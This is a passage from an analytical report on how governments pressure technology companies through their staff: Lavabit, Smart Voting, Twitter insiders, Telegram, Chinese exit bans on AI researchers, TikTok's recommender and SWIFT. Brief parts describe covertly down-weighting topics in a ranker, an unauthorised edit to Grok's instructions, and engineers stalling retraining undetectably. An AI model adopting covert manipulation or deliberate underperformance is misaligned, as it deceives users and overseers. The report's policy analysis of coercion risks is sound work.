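Apple could fight its orders for months or years because both governments dealt with the company, which had lawyers and money. A government can also target individuals at a company, such as an owner, a local manager, or an engineer with the right password. It can fine them, arrest them, pay them or stop them leaving the country, even when it cannot order the company to do what it wants. The best-documented cases come from email, app stores and social networks. In 2026 China began to restrict the people who build its AI models.

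### Lavabit's encryption keys

Ladar Levison owned and ran Lavabit, a small American email service marketed on privacy. On 28 June 2013 the FBI obtained a court order to record whom one customer was writing to and when, but not the content of the messages. The customer's name is sealed, but press reports identified him as Edward Snowden, who had just leaked documents from the National Security Agency. Lavabit encrypted all traffic to and from its servers, so the FBI's recording device was useless without the company's private keys. According to the Fourth Circuit's *In Re* (2014), the ruling in Levison's appeal, Lavabit had only five pairs of keys for more than 400,000 customers. Giving the FBI a key to monitor one customer could therefore expose all of them.

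Levison first refused, then offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it when the 60-day order ended. Daily updates would cost another $1,500. The government turned him down because it wanted the data as it arrived and had no way to check what he handed over. When a government distrusts someone, it will often prefer to get their key than to rely on their help, because it can test whether the key works.

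On 1 August a judge gave Levison until 5 p.m. the next day to surrender the keys. He handed the FBI an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. The judge then imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, and two days later Levison produced the keys in usable form. He closed Lavabit the same day, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit*. A gag order prevented him from telling his customers why. That autumn, still under the order, he told a reporter that if there was a case, he had to pretend it didn't exist, in WNYC's *Lavabit Founder Talks about Snowden While Under a Gag Order* (2013). The court lifted the gag order and released the documents in early October, Common Dreams (2013) reported.

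The government won in court but gained little. It had already lost six weeks of data, and the closed service produced no new traffic to read. The keys might have decrypted older messages, but only if someone had recorded them and Lavabit's settings allowed it. Levison had made the keys nearly worthless by using his power to halt the service, though he lost his business by doing so.

Few AI executives could close their company as Levison did. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Lavabit E-Mail Service Shut Down* that Levison could do so because he owned the company, whereas the managers of a public corporation answer to shareholders. Closing an AI developer would also achieve less if the government had already copied the weights, because it could keep running the model without the company.

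The Fourth Circuit upheld the sanctions in April 2014 but never decided whether the law let the government demand the keys, because Levison had not raised that question in the lower court. He had appeared at one hearing without a lawyer, and had objected to surrendering the keys under the original order in only one sentence. An engineer whom agents visit at home could easily make the same mistake, though a large developer's legal department would not.

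### Russia's threats over a voting app

In 2021 associates of the jailed opposition politician Alexei Navalny offered Russians an app called Smart Voting, which showed the candidate in each district with the best chance of beating the ruling party. On 19 August, Russia's communications regulator ordered Apple and Google to disable access to the app because of its links to Navalny's outlawed foundation, according to Meduza (2021). The companies left the app available for four weeks after the order.

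On 16 September, the day before a three-day parliamentary election began, the regulator threatened Apple and Google with fines. Their representatives attended a meeting of an upper house commission but could not say what the companies would do, according to Interfax's *Smart Voting app removed from Google Play and App Store* (2021). The same day, Vasily Piskarev, who led a parliamentary committee on foreign interference, said the companies' staff could face criminal charges if the Smart Voting app stayed. By the next morning, both companies had removed it from their Russian stores.

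Piskarev made his threat in public. The reports of private threats come from unnamed sources, whose accounts broadly agree. A person close to Google said officials had threatened to imprison its local employees, according to Fortune (2021). Sources told the New York Times that the officials had named particular people. According to RFE/RL, a source told the news agency AFP that Apple's staff had faced "bullying tactics and threats of arrest". Several reporters may have spoken to some of the same people. The Kremlin welcomed the removal as "compliance with legal requirements".

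Apple and Google could easily have paid a fine, and Russia could not arrest their executives in California, but it could arrest their employees in Moscow. Those employees probably had no authority over the app stores. The threat worked anyway because the people who did have that authority did not want anyone to go to prison over an app. The companies also gave up little by complying, since the app remained available outside Russia.

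A developer can avoid threats to its staff by keeping them out of countries that might make such threats, although it would lose business there. It can't keep them out of its home country.

The removal also affected Telegram, a messaging company that Russia may not have needed to threaten. Telegram removed Smart Voting's bot during the election. Its founder, Pavel Durov, said he took his lead from the two companies because they set the rules that app developers have to follow, according to The Moscow Times (2024).

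### Saudi agents inside Twitter

In November 2019, American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with acting as unregistered agents of Saudi Arabia, along with a Saudi man accused of being their go-between. Ahmad Abouammo had managed Twitter's relations with media and public figures in the Middle East. Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the site running. The criminal complaint alleged that in 2015 Alzabarah looked up the private data of more than 6,000 accounts, including at least 33 that Saudi police had also asked Twitter about through its official emergency channel.

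A jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as a foreign agent, fraud, money laundering and falsifying records, though it acquitted him on several other fraud counts. He had received a luxury watch and $200,000. Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him in December 2015, so he has not been tried.

Prosecutors built their case on payments, and nobody proved that Saudi officials threatened either man, so this wasn't coercion in the ordinary sense. But it shows that a government needs little cooperation from a company when one employee can act alone. Twitter's management never agreed to help, and could have kept refusing Saudi requests in good faith while an engineer fulfilled them.

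Some changes to a model's behaviour are easier than retraining it and almost as easy as looking up a user's phone number. In May 2025 the developer xAI said that someone had bypassed the company's review process and altered the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok without authorisation. Grok had begun to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours because the result was so clumsy, but a government's recruit would presumably try something subtler.

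### Telegram after its founder's arrest

Durov owned Telegram and controlled its policies himself. The company was based in Dubai and had a reputation for ignoring requests from police. On 24 August 2024 French police arrested him at an airport outside Paris. Four days later judges placed him under formal investigation for offences including complicity in crimes committed on Telegram and refusal to give the authorities information they had lawfully requested. They set bail at €5 million and barred him from leaving France.

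On 23 September Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. It had previously said it would do this only for terrorism suspects. By Telegram's figures, it met 14 American requests in the first nine months of 2024 and about 900 over the whole year.

Durov said that "little has changed", that Telegram had been able to disclose such data since 2018, and that the new wording only made its policy the same everywhere. The increase in the American figures is hard to reconcile with that, although some of it may have come from police who had never bothered to ask before. Given the timing, the arrest probably caused the change or at least hastened it. But Telegram was also facing new European rules on online platforms, and no public evidence shows that Durov made a bargain with the French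 authorities.

Many people would consider this arrest a good use of state power, because France acted through judges and the investigation concerned serious crimes, including the distribution of child abuse images. But it also shows a weakness of companies that depend on one person. France had struggled to get answers from Telegram, which is based in Dubai, and gained leverage over the company by arresting its owner when he landed. Telegram had no independent board that could have taken over the decision while he was in custody.

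### China's travel limits on AI researchers and founders

The Chinese government has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, some university researchers and executives of state firms. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned them from going.

The first reported exit ban on AI founders concerned Manus, a company whose software carries out tasks such as research and web browsing. Manus started in China and moved to Singapore in 2025, laying off staff in China. Meta bought it that December for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country. Bloomberg's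 *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to three unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times.

Beijing later blocked the sale on national security grounds. In August Manus was preparing to operate independently again, and it told some users it would delete data they had created since the purchase, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It isn't clear how much the travel ban contributed to the deal's reversal, since China could also punish Meta's other business there. But moving the company to Singapore did not protect its founders once they returned to Beijing.

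In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before travelling abroad. Previously, some had to report their trips but did not need permission. Agencies were choosing people for the restrictions based on their importance to the country, regardless of seniority or employer, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). All of this came from unnamed sources. The ministry responsible for the technology industry did not respond to Bloomberg, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Ghosh's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026).

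By late September, the limits reportedly covered some families too, and spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips. *Побоюються витоку технологій* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of another Bloomberg report, says two sources knew of several people whom agencies had already notified, and that Beijing planned to add more names over time. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the same report, says the measures were not a complete ban and that it was unclear whether they applied to every restricted employee's family.

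The legal basis is clearer for outright bans than for these approvals. China's 2013 exit-and-entry law already allowed some bans on national security grounds. Under Article 4 of a more specific regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026, ministries can also bar citizens from leaving if they have violated export-control, technology-trade "or other regulations" in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Article 6 requires the authorities to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but lets them say nothing if telling the person could affect national security, so someone could learn of a ban only at the airport. Both articles appear in Sinocism's English translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

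Specialists disagree about when Article 4 applies. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, say that it applies only to people who have broken a rule, and that the authorities can't stop someone from leaving just because of their job or employer. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note from a Japanese trade-security organisation, says it is a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken a specific export rule. The wording supports Song and Guan's view that there must be a violation, but "other regulations" covers a great deal. A ban under Article 4 has no fixed term, whereas the regulation's other bans on citizens last between six months and three years.

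On Song and Guan's reading, the new regulation can't be the basis for the approvals Bloomberg described, because agencies were reportedly choosing people for their importance and had started months before the regulation took effect. Officials may be relying on the 2013 law or on informal instructions to employers. An engineer would have difficulty challenging such an instruction, since there may be no written decision to appeal.

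The limits are reportedly meant to keep technology and expertise in China. None of these reports says that Beijing has used the limits to make a company change a model. But someone whose family needs the state's permission to travel has a strong reason to cooperate if officials later ask for such a change, and can't easily move abroad to avoid the request.

### Who is within reach, and what they can do alone

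Governments have the most power over people who live in their territory or have family there. They can sometimes also pressure people abroad who need to visit or do business there, as American officials did when they threatened the directors of SWIFT, a payment network based in Belgium. American AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a leading AI company, suggests that Washington could speed up visa renewals for staff of cooperative companies and make them harder for others. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had already affected the company's foreign employees, who risked losing access to models they had helped to build.

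A developer could spread its staff across several countries so that no single government could reach all of them. This helps if a change requires approval from staff in more than one country. Otherwise it makes things worse, as it did for Apple and Google, because the government of each additional country can threaten the staff there.

The number of people who must take part matters as much as where they live. Levison could surrender Lavabit's keys alone, and Alzabarah allegedly needed no help to look up thousands of users. If a second employee has to approve a change, the government must pressure that person too, and either employee might tell a manager, a lawyer or a journalist. Requiring a second approval offers less protection when both employees work in the same office and the police can visit them on the same evening.

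How easily someone can resist an order also depends on whether officials can detect the refusal. Anyone with a phone could check whether Smart Voting was still in the app stores, and the FBI could see at once that Levison's printout was useless. An engineer ordered by a government to retrain a model has more room to stall, because training runs fail for ordinary reasons and an outsider would find it hard to tell an honest failure from a deliberate one.

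By these standards, a government can more easily force an individual to switch off a model than to retrain it. Copying the weights may be the most dangerous demand, because one person with enough access might be able to do it, the government can check the result by running the model, and the company can't undo it. A developer worried about coercion should therefore make sure that no employee, including the chief executive, can copy the weights alone.

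Secrecy helps the government in all these cases. Employees who refuse publicly may get support from colleagues, customers and politicians. Levison couldn't ask his customers for help while his case was in court, and a Chinese researcher may not know that officials have imposed a ban.

### Tacit knowledge and the threat to resign

AI companies have some protection that steelworks don't, because much of their value is in what their employees know. jhallard argues that no one has a reliable recipe for building the best models. Researchers decide which experiments to trust and why a training run has gone wrong by relying on tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgement that hasn't been written down. A government could seize the computers, code and data and still be unable to build the next model.

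The most important researchers can also afford to leave, since many are already rich. Many joined because they believed in a company's mission, and California law lets them move to a competitor. Money alone doesn't seem enough to replace a team that works well together. Meta hired prominent researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars each, but it had not caught up with the leading companies when jhallard wrote in 2026.

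In the essay's scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals after a long legal fight. The company complies, but the work takes twice as long as usual because people have stopped working late and started protecting themselves with paperwork. Three or four senior people leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. Managers have to reorganise their teams, and investors grow nervous about the government's next move. The state rescues the company with loans in exchange for seats on its board, and security clearances slow the work further. In the end the government controls a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

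Nobody has tested this on a real laboratory, and jhallard presents it as a thought experiment. The closest real case, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, offers only limited support. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about three months after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, so a public fight with the government did not stop it from building leading models. But Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand, which may have kept its staff loyal, and a company that gave in might have lost more of them.

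The bigger problem is that even in this scenario the government gets the altered model before the company declines. Officials who want a model that will keep improving for years have good reason to treat its builders well, but those who want one change before an election, or a copy of the weights during a war, may not care about the company's condition two years later. jhallard also expects the first slowdown to be invisible to officials, so they may not see the damage coming.

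Resignations can make the next demand easier, because the employees who objected most strongly are the most likely to leave, and their replacements will know what the job involves. An employee who resigns and says why may alert the public, but one who leaves quietly under a confidentiality agreement mostly removes an obstacle. Staying and refusing to do the work would often protect users better, though it is much harder for the employee.

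Travel limits weaken employees' threat to leave. A researcher at DeepSeek can resign but may be unable to take a job abroad, and any other Chinese employer is subject to the same government. The limits may hurt China later, as Bloomberg's May report suggested that engineers with global ambitions might go abroad earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict.

Automation could remove much of this protection everywhere. Every leading AI company is trying to automate its own research, and jhallard concedes that this undermines the essay's main argument. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, because it would be ruined if enough of them left or slowed down. A laboratory where 15 executives oversee automated research would be more like an ordinary defence contractor, and governments know how to pressure executives. A government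 might therefore do better to wait until the research is automated. If AI systems did the retraining and were corrigible in the way their developers intend, they would not resign or deliberately work slowly in response to a change that a coerced executive had approved.

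## TikTok's recommendation algorithm between Beijing and Washington

China restricts the export of some machine-learning systems and the travel of the people who build them. One of these systems chooses the videos that TikTok shows each user. China could order ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed the system, to alter it and could forbid a sale, while the United States could block Americans from using TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control. In January 2026, more than five years after the first American order to sell, a joint venture with mostly American owners took over retraining the system for American users. ByteDance still owns the original and licenses a copy to the venture.

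### How the recommender chooses videos

By 2024 TikTok had about 170 million monthly users in the United States and more than a billion worldwide. According to Judge Douglas Ginsburg's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the American divestment law, the recommender picks a pool of candidate videos for each user, and machine-learning models then score and rank them by their likely appeal to that user. TikTok can also override the ranking by promoting a video, which it calls "heating", or by filtering it out.

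A simplified ranker of this kind might score each video as

score = v₁ × P(like) + v₂ × P(comment) + v₃ × expected watch time.

Models trained on users' behaviour make the three predictions. Employees choose the multipliers v₁, v₂ and v₃, which set how much each outcome counts. An engineer who wanted to suppress a subject could cut the score of every video about it by a fifth, or retrain the models on data that understated people's interest in it. Each user's feed is different and changes constantly, so hardly anyone would notice that some videos had become rarer.

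Where user data is stored affects who can read it, and a government with the data could use it for espionage, such as tracking federal employees or looking for blackmail material. But moving the data to American servers doesn't change what people see if engineers in China still write and train the recommendation algorithm. Control of the training is the greater power because it could be used to secretly influence what 170 million people watch. ByteDance held this form of modification authority while subject to Chinese laws that require companies to help with intelligence work.

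### The plan with Oracle

ByteDance spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating with American officials over how it could keep TikTok. Under its last proposal, from August 2022, a separate subsidiary called TikTok U.S. Data Security would run the sensitive parts of the American business, and the government would approve its key managers. Oracle, an American software company, would store American users' data and inspect the source code, including the recommender's. The government could order TikTok to shut down in the United States under certain circumstances, which TikTok called a "kill switch".

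The plan would have given Washington some authority to shut TikTok down and left ByteDance with most of the authority to modify the algorithm, subject to inspection. A kill switch is a poor remedy for covert manipulation because officials have to discover the manipulation before they know to use the switch.

Officials rejected the plan mainly because some American data would still go to China and ByteDance could still influence how TikTok operated. They also didn't trust ByteDance to comply and lacked the staff to check. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) cites a Justice Department official's declaration that TikTok's algorithms ran to about two billion lines of code, which Oracle thought would take three years to review. The official added that even a complete review couldn't show that TikTok would use its features only for harmless commercial purposes. This objection is good because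 the same tool can promote a singer's new video or propaganda.

TikTok adopted parts of the plan anyway, but struggled to separate the new unit from ByteDance. Two former employees told Fortune (2024) that the unit had its own chat system on Oracle's servers, but that its staff mostly used a version ByteDance controlled from China because colleagues elsewhere in TikTok couldn't join the separate one. According to Fortune (2024), government lawyers said in a July 2024 court filing that employees had sent sensitive data about American users through the company's chat system, and that some of it had ended up on Chinese servers. The lawyers were arguing one side of a case, but ByteDance itself has admitted that employees accessed journalists' data during an internal investigation, according to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*.

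### Beijing's veto

On 14 August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell whatever supported TikTok's American operation. Two weeks later China added technology for personalised recommendations based on data analysis to its list of technologies that need an export licence. The new entry covered TikTok's recommender without naming the company. ByteDance could still have sold the brand and the user accounts without Beijing's permission, but the buyer would have had to build a new recommender.

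China used export law to keep control of a machine-learning system, as the United States would do with two Claude models in June 2026. The rule let Beijing block the transfer of the power to change TikTok's recommendations to anyone outside its control, but it didn't require ByteDance to change any of them.

The veto also gave China something to bargain with. In April 2025 a deal was reportedly almost finished, but Beijing would no longer approve it after Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods. American and Chinese negotiators reportedly agreed on a structure that September, and the final deal looked much the same, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026).

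### The divestment law in court

Congress passed its own law in April 2024. It barred American companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance carried out a "qualified divestiture". The President had to determine that no foreign adversary would control the app afterwards and that the deal ruled out any operational relationship with ByteDance, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". ByteDance could keep a stake of less than 20%.

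American law required ByteDance to give up the recommender that Americans used, but Chinese law let Beijing forbid this. If neither government compromised, TikTok would have to close in the United States or run without the recommender, its main attraction.

The American government defended the law on the grounds that China could collect Americans' data and secretly manipulate what they saw. The D.C. Circuit accepted both arguments in December 2024, although Judge Ginsburg noted, in a passage quoted by Reason, that the government "lacks specific intelligence" that China had ever coerced TikTok into manipulating content in the United States. The government did say that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China at Beijing's demand.

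Ginsburg also remarked that TikTok "never squarely denies" having manipulated content. *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises this remark for shifting the burden of proof onto TikTok. The criticism is fair, because a company can't easily prove that it never did something. Still, TikTok would have had little to lose by issuing a flat denial if it was true.

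The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025 by nine votes to none, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*, but it relied only on the concern about data. In the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the justices assumed, without deciding, that the law had to pass a free-speech test. They applied a moderately strict one, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not to burden much more speech than necessary. They found that the law met this test because it sought to prevent China from obtaining the personal data of 170 million people. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data, but the Court deferred to the government's judgement that it might.

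TikTok argued that the fear of manipulation was about content and should therefore trigger a much stricter test. The Court didn't decide which test applied, because it thought Congress would have passed the law over data concerns alone. That left open whether the government may force a company to give up a recommender because a foreign state might secretly retrain it. A law that forced the sale of a chatbot because a foreign state might slant its answers would raise the same question.

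Trump returned to office the day after the law took effect and repeatedly postponed enforcing it. His Attorney General, Pam Bondi, sent letters assuring Apple, Google and Oracle that they could keep working with TikTok. In the letter to Apple, the Department of Justice said the company had not broken the law and gave up any claims against it. Rozenshtein (2025) objects in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that the theory behind the letter would let a president nullify Congress's foreign-affairs laws whenever they were inconvenient. The postponements also meant that TikTok's survival in the United States depended on Trump's goodwill for a year.

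### Who owns and retrains the American copy

Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* describes the January 2026 arrangement. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX each hold 15% of the venture. ByteDance holds 19.9%, just under the legal limit. The remaining 35.1% belongs to a group that includes computer executive Michael Dell's family office and affiliates of the investment firms Susquehanna and General Atlantic.

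ByteDance is the venture's largest single shareholder. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors would hold nearly another third, so ByteDance and firms with money in it own about half. Many of those firms are American and don't answer to Beijing, but they have reason to avoid a quarrel that would reduce ByteDance's value. The board has seven members, most of them American, and includes Shou Chew, who runs TikTok globally.

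The venture retrains, tests and updates the recommender on American users' data in Oracle's American data centres. It reviews the source code with Oracle's help and makes the final decisions on content moderation. ByteDance still owns the algorithm's intellectual property, according to a Legis1 summary of a Congressional Research Service analysis. Companies wholly owned by ByteDance still run the commercial side in the United States, including advertising and e-commerce (Zhang and Xing, 2025, *TikTok CEO Updates U.S. Operations, Announces New Data Security Joint Venture*).

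According to Fortune (2026), the result looked much like the plan ByteDance had proposed in 2022. The data centres, code review and name of the American unit are similar. But under that plan ByteDance would have owned the unit that checked its work. It now holds a minority of the shares, and someone else retrains the algorithm.

It is unclear how much that retraining achieves. In the simplified formula, training on American data would change the predictions but not necessarily the multipliers or the filters, which ByteDance may have written into the code. Senator Edward Markey asked the venture in May 2026 whether it would retrain the whole recommender or only parts of it, and whether ByteDance had handed over the code once or would keep supplying updates. He thought the licence was exactly the kind of continuing relationship Congress had tried to prohibit. He also described how ByteDance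 could hide a malicious change in an urgent security update, forcing the venture either to install it at once or to leave users exposed during a long review.

Markey had opposed the 2024 law and wanted TikTok to stay online, so his doubts didn't come from hostility to the app. He asked for answers by 18 June.

### The venture's first months

Within days of the deal, some users complained that they couldn't upload videos critical of the Trump administration. The venture blamed a power failure at a data centre. Such a failure could stop uploads, and the complaints alone can't establish whether anyone interfered. Users can't easily tell a technical fault from censorship, whichever government they suspect.

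In July, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, issued the government's most detailed public assessment. *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded that a 2022 law no longer barred federal employees from using TikTok on their work devices. The office reasoned that ByteDance no longer "developed" the American app because the venture was retraining and revising its most important component. It also read "owned" in the law to mean a controlling stake, which ByteDance no longer had. In August, Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) withdrew the White House budget office's guidance that had kept TikTok off government devices.

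The opinion is weak evidence about how the venture behaves, because its facts about retraining, data access and outside audits come from a letter by the venture's own general counsel. The office's lawyers quoted the 2024 law's ban on cooperation over the algorithm but didn't discuss the licence from ByteDance.

Federal scrutiny may also have decreased. Raw Story's *Insiders blow lid off 'sweetheart' deal TikTok reached with Trump DOJ* (2026) reports that a $400 million settlement of child-safety claims against TikTok ended a federal monitoring requirement. Raw Story is openly hostile to Trump, and even if its report is accurate, ending the requirement doesn't show that anyone tampered with the recommender. But it would leave the public more dependent on what the venture chooses to disclose.

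### Whether the pressure moved to Washington

The deal arguably reduced state pressure because the venture now controls changes to the American feed. If Chinese officials told ByteDance to bury a subject in the United States, ByteDance would have to persuade the venture to do it or slip the change past the venture's and Oracle's reviewers. Beijing could stop ByteDance from licensing improvements, but the venture would presumably still have its copy of the algorithm, which would gradually become outdated. China has therefore lost considerable power over the feed, provided that the venture does the work it has promised.

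Critics reply that the pressure now comes from Washington. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) accuses Trump of effectively giving his friends a controlling stake. The Race to the Bottom's *TikTok's Journey to the West* notes that Trump has worked with MGX on large cryptocurrency and data-centre projects, and that G42, one of MGX's founders, has had ties to Chinese companies. The American government has no shares or board seat, but Built In reported before the deal closed that the government expected a fee of several billion dollars for arranging it. Owners with so much other business before the government might change the feed to please officials without being ordered to.

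No public evidence shows that Washington has made the venture alter its recommendations. But American officials acted against ByteDance without waiting for similar evidence, because Chinese law gave Beijing the means to compel the company. By that standard, Washington's influence over the venture's owners deserves concern too.

The two risks aren't equal, though. The American government conceded in court that choosing what appears on TikTok is speech, so if the venture were ordered to slant its feed, it could make a strong constitutional argument before independent judges. ByteDance has no comparable protection in China. The American protection only helps, however, if the venture's owners are willing to use it.

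The deal seems to have reduced Beijing's power over American feeds and increased Washington's. It changed little for TikTok's users in most other countries, who still depend on the recommender that ByteDance controls. The two governments divided the power to retrain the recommender by territory. ByteDance doesn't need the venture's consent to change the version used abroad, and nothing public suggests that the venture needs ByteDance's consent to retrain the American one. A government that wants to alter one of the feeds therefore needs to pressure only one company.

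## SWIFT: a payment network under American and European pressure

SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions, is a Belgian cooperative owned by about 2,400 financial institutions around the world and overseen by a group of central banks, whereas a single company controls each version of TikTok's feed. SWIFT's international ownership did not protect it from American coercion. From 2001 the US Treasury secretly obtained its records, and in 2018 SWIFT suspended Iranian banks under pressure from American sanctions that the European Union opposed.

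### How SWIFT works and who runs it

SWIFT began in 1973 as a replacement for telex. It carries messages between banks but doesn't hold money. When a German importer pays a Korean supplier in dollars, the banks involved use SWIFT messages to agree on which accounts to debit and credit. The money then moves between accounts that banks hold with one another, usually including one in the United States. A bank that SWIFT disconnects keeps its money but has great trouble moving it abroad. SWIFT therefore has a kind of halt authority over each of its customers, much as an AI developer can close one customer's account.

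Few banks can do without SWIFT. Its general counsel, Nathan Van De Velde, told a Belgian parliamentary committee in February 2025 that the network connected more than 11,500 institutions and carried payments equal to the world's annual output about every three days, according to the committee's report, *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (Vermeersch and Piedboeuf, 2025).

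National groups of members propose SWIFT's 25 directors, and the shareholders elect them. Countries that use the network more get more seats. In 2021 the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Belgium, Germany and France had two directors each, according to CFONB (2021), a French body for banking standards. Together they were one seat short of a majority, and the United States had only 8% of the board.

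The central banks of eleven industrial countries, known as the G-10, oversee SWIFT together with the European Central Bank, with the National Bank of Belgium in the lead. Since 2012 they have also shared information with a wider forum that has included the central banks of China, India and Russia. The overseers mostly check that the network is secure and reliable. SWIFT describes their main instrument as "moral suasion", meaning they persuade rather than give orders.

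Belgium has since strengthened its position with a 2025 law that gives the National Bank of Belgium enforceable powers over SWIFT, including better access to information, as bank staff Goret and de Guzman (2025) explain in *The 2025 Financial and Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report*. SWIFT is a cooperative with members in 200 countries, but it must have its legal home in one of them, and only Belgium can enforce the rules. The other central banks still take part in oversight.

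### The American subpoenas

SWIFT used to store its messages at two data centres, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, so that either could take over if the other failed. Even a payment from Paris to Madrid therefore left a copy in the United States. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began serving subpoenas on SWIFT's American branch to search its records for terrorist financing. These subpoenas needed no approval from Belgium, where SWIFT is based. Keeping a second centre for reliability had given a second government a way to obtain the messages.

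The Treasury wanted the arrangement kept secret. The Register (2006) reported that SWIFT took steps to protect its customers' data but couldn't tell the customers. The G-10 central banks learned of the subpoenas in 2002 and treated them as outside their job, which was financial stability. So a dozen institutions from different countries knew about the transfers for four years, and none of them told the public before the press revealed the secret in June 2006.

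Belgium's privacy commission started an audit within days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Belgian Data Protection Authority Outlaws Transfer of Banking Records*. In September it concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian law by not notifying the authorities and not following the rules on sending personal data outside Europe. The commission accepted that American and European law conflicted, but said SWIFT had "committed a number of errors of judgement", as quoted in EDRi's *SWIFT found in breach of Belgian laws*. The EU's data-protection authorities, meeting as a group, also found breaches.

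None of this stopped the transfers. Belgium's prime minister, Guy Verhofstadt, said his government would not take legal action to end them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*. SWIFT (2006) replied to the commission that the subpoenas were lawful and mandatory and had left it no choice.

Two years later the commission largely agreed. After a year of hearings and requests for evidence, it decided in December 2008 that SWIFT complied with Belgian data-protection law and that no further action was necessary (Van Overstraeten and Cumbley, *SWIFT receives clean bill of health*, 2009). It also concluded that SWIFT had to obey lawful subpoenas in the United States, according to SWIFT (2008). By then American and European negotiators had agreed on assurances about how the Treasury would use the data, which may have made the commission's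 decision easier. But under the commission's reasoning, European law was unlikely to shield a company in SWIFT's position from an American order, because SWIFT had to hand over the records as long as it had a branch and kept them in the United States.

### Moving the data to Switzerland

In October 2007 SWIFT announced a new centre in Switzerland that would let it process European messages in a "closed loop", according to a timeline by Surveillant Identity (2014), a blog on privacy. By the start of 2010 it was storing messages between European countries only in Europe. The Treasury could still subpoena the American branch, but the branch no longer held those messages.

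Washington now had to ask. In February 2010 the European Parliament voted down a temporary agreement that would have kept the data flowing. A revised agreement took effect that August, with these main terms:

- the Treasury must send each request for data to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks that it is justified and as narrow as possible;
- American analysts may search the data only if they already have reason to suspect a link to terrorism;
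- independent overseers, including one the EU appoints, can block searches.

SWIFT still sends the data in bulk, so the Treasury holds records about many people nobody suspects of anything. Europol is also an imperfect check, because it receives leads from the programme, which gives it an interest in approving requests. The Americans recovered most of the access they had lost, but they had to accept conditions, and a parliament that represented the people in the records was able to reject the first version of the agreement.

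Where a company keeps its data therefore matters, and the same would apply to a developer's weights. A developer that keeps a backup copy in a second country to protect against accidents gives that country's government something to seize. If a developer moves all its copies out of a country, that country's government has to negotiate unless it has other leverage over the company.

### Iran in 2012: the same demand from both sides

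The United States could also pressure SWIFT through its control over access to the American financial system. This first became important in early 2012, when the United States and Europe were both tightening sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. American senators wanted to punish SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. In March the EU passed a regulation barring SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on the EU's own sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them.

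SWIFT presents this as obedience to the law, saying that as a Belgian company it must comply with EU regulation and "cannot arbitrarily choose which jurisdiction's sanction regime to follow". The Washington Examiner's *Trump Admin Facing Pressure to Sanction Iran's Financial Sector* instead says that SWIFT barred Iran "under the threat of congressional sanctions". Both accounts fit the facts, since European law and American threats required the same thing. The American threat may also have helped persuade European governments to act. When the EU took many of the banks off its sanctions list in January 2016, under the nuclear deal with Iran, SWIFT reconnected them.

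SWIFT did resist some political pressure in these years. In October 2014, SWIFT (2014) publicly refused calls to disconnect Israeli and Russian institutions. The EU had not ordered it to disconnect them.

### Iran in 2018: a choice between Washington and Brussels

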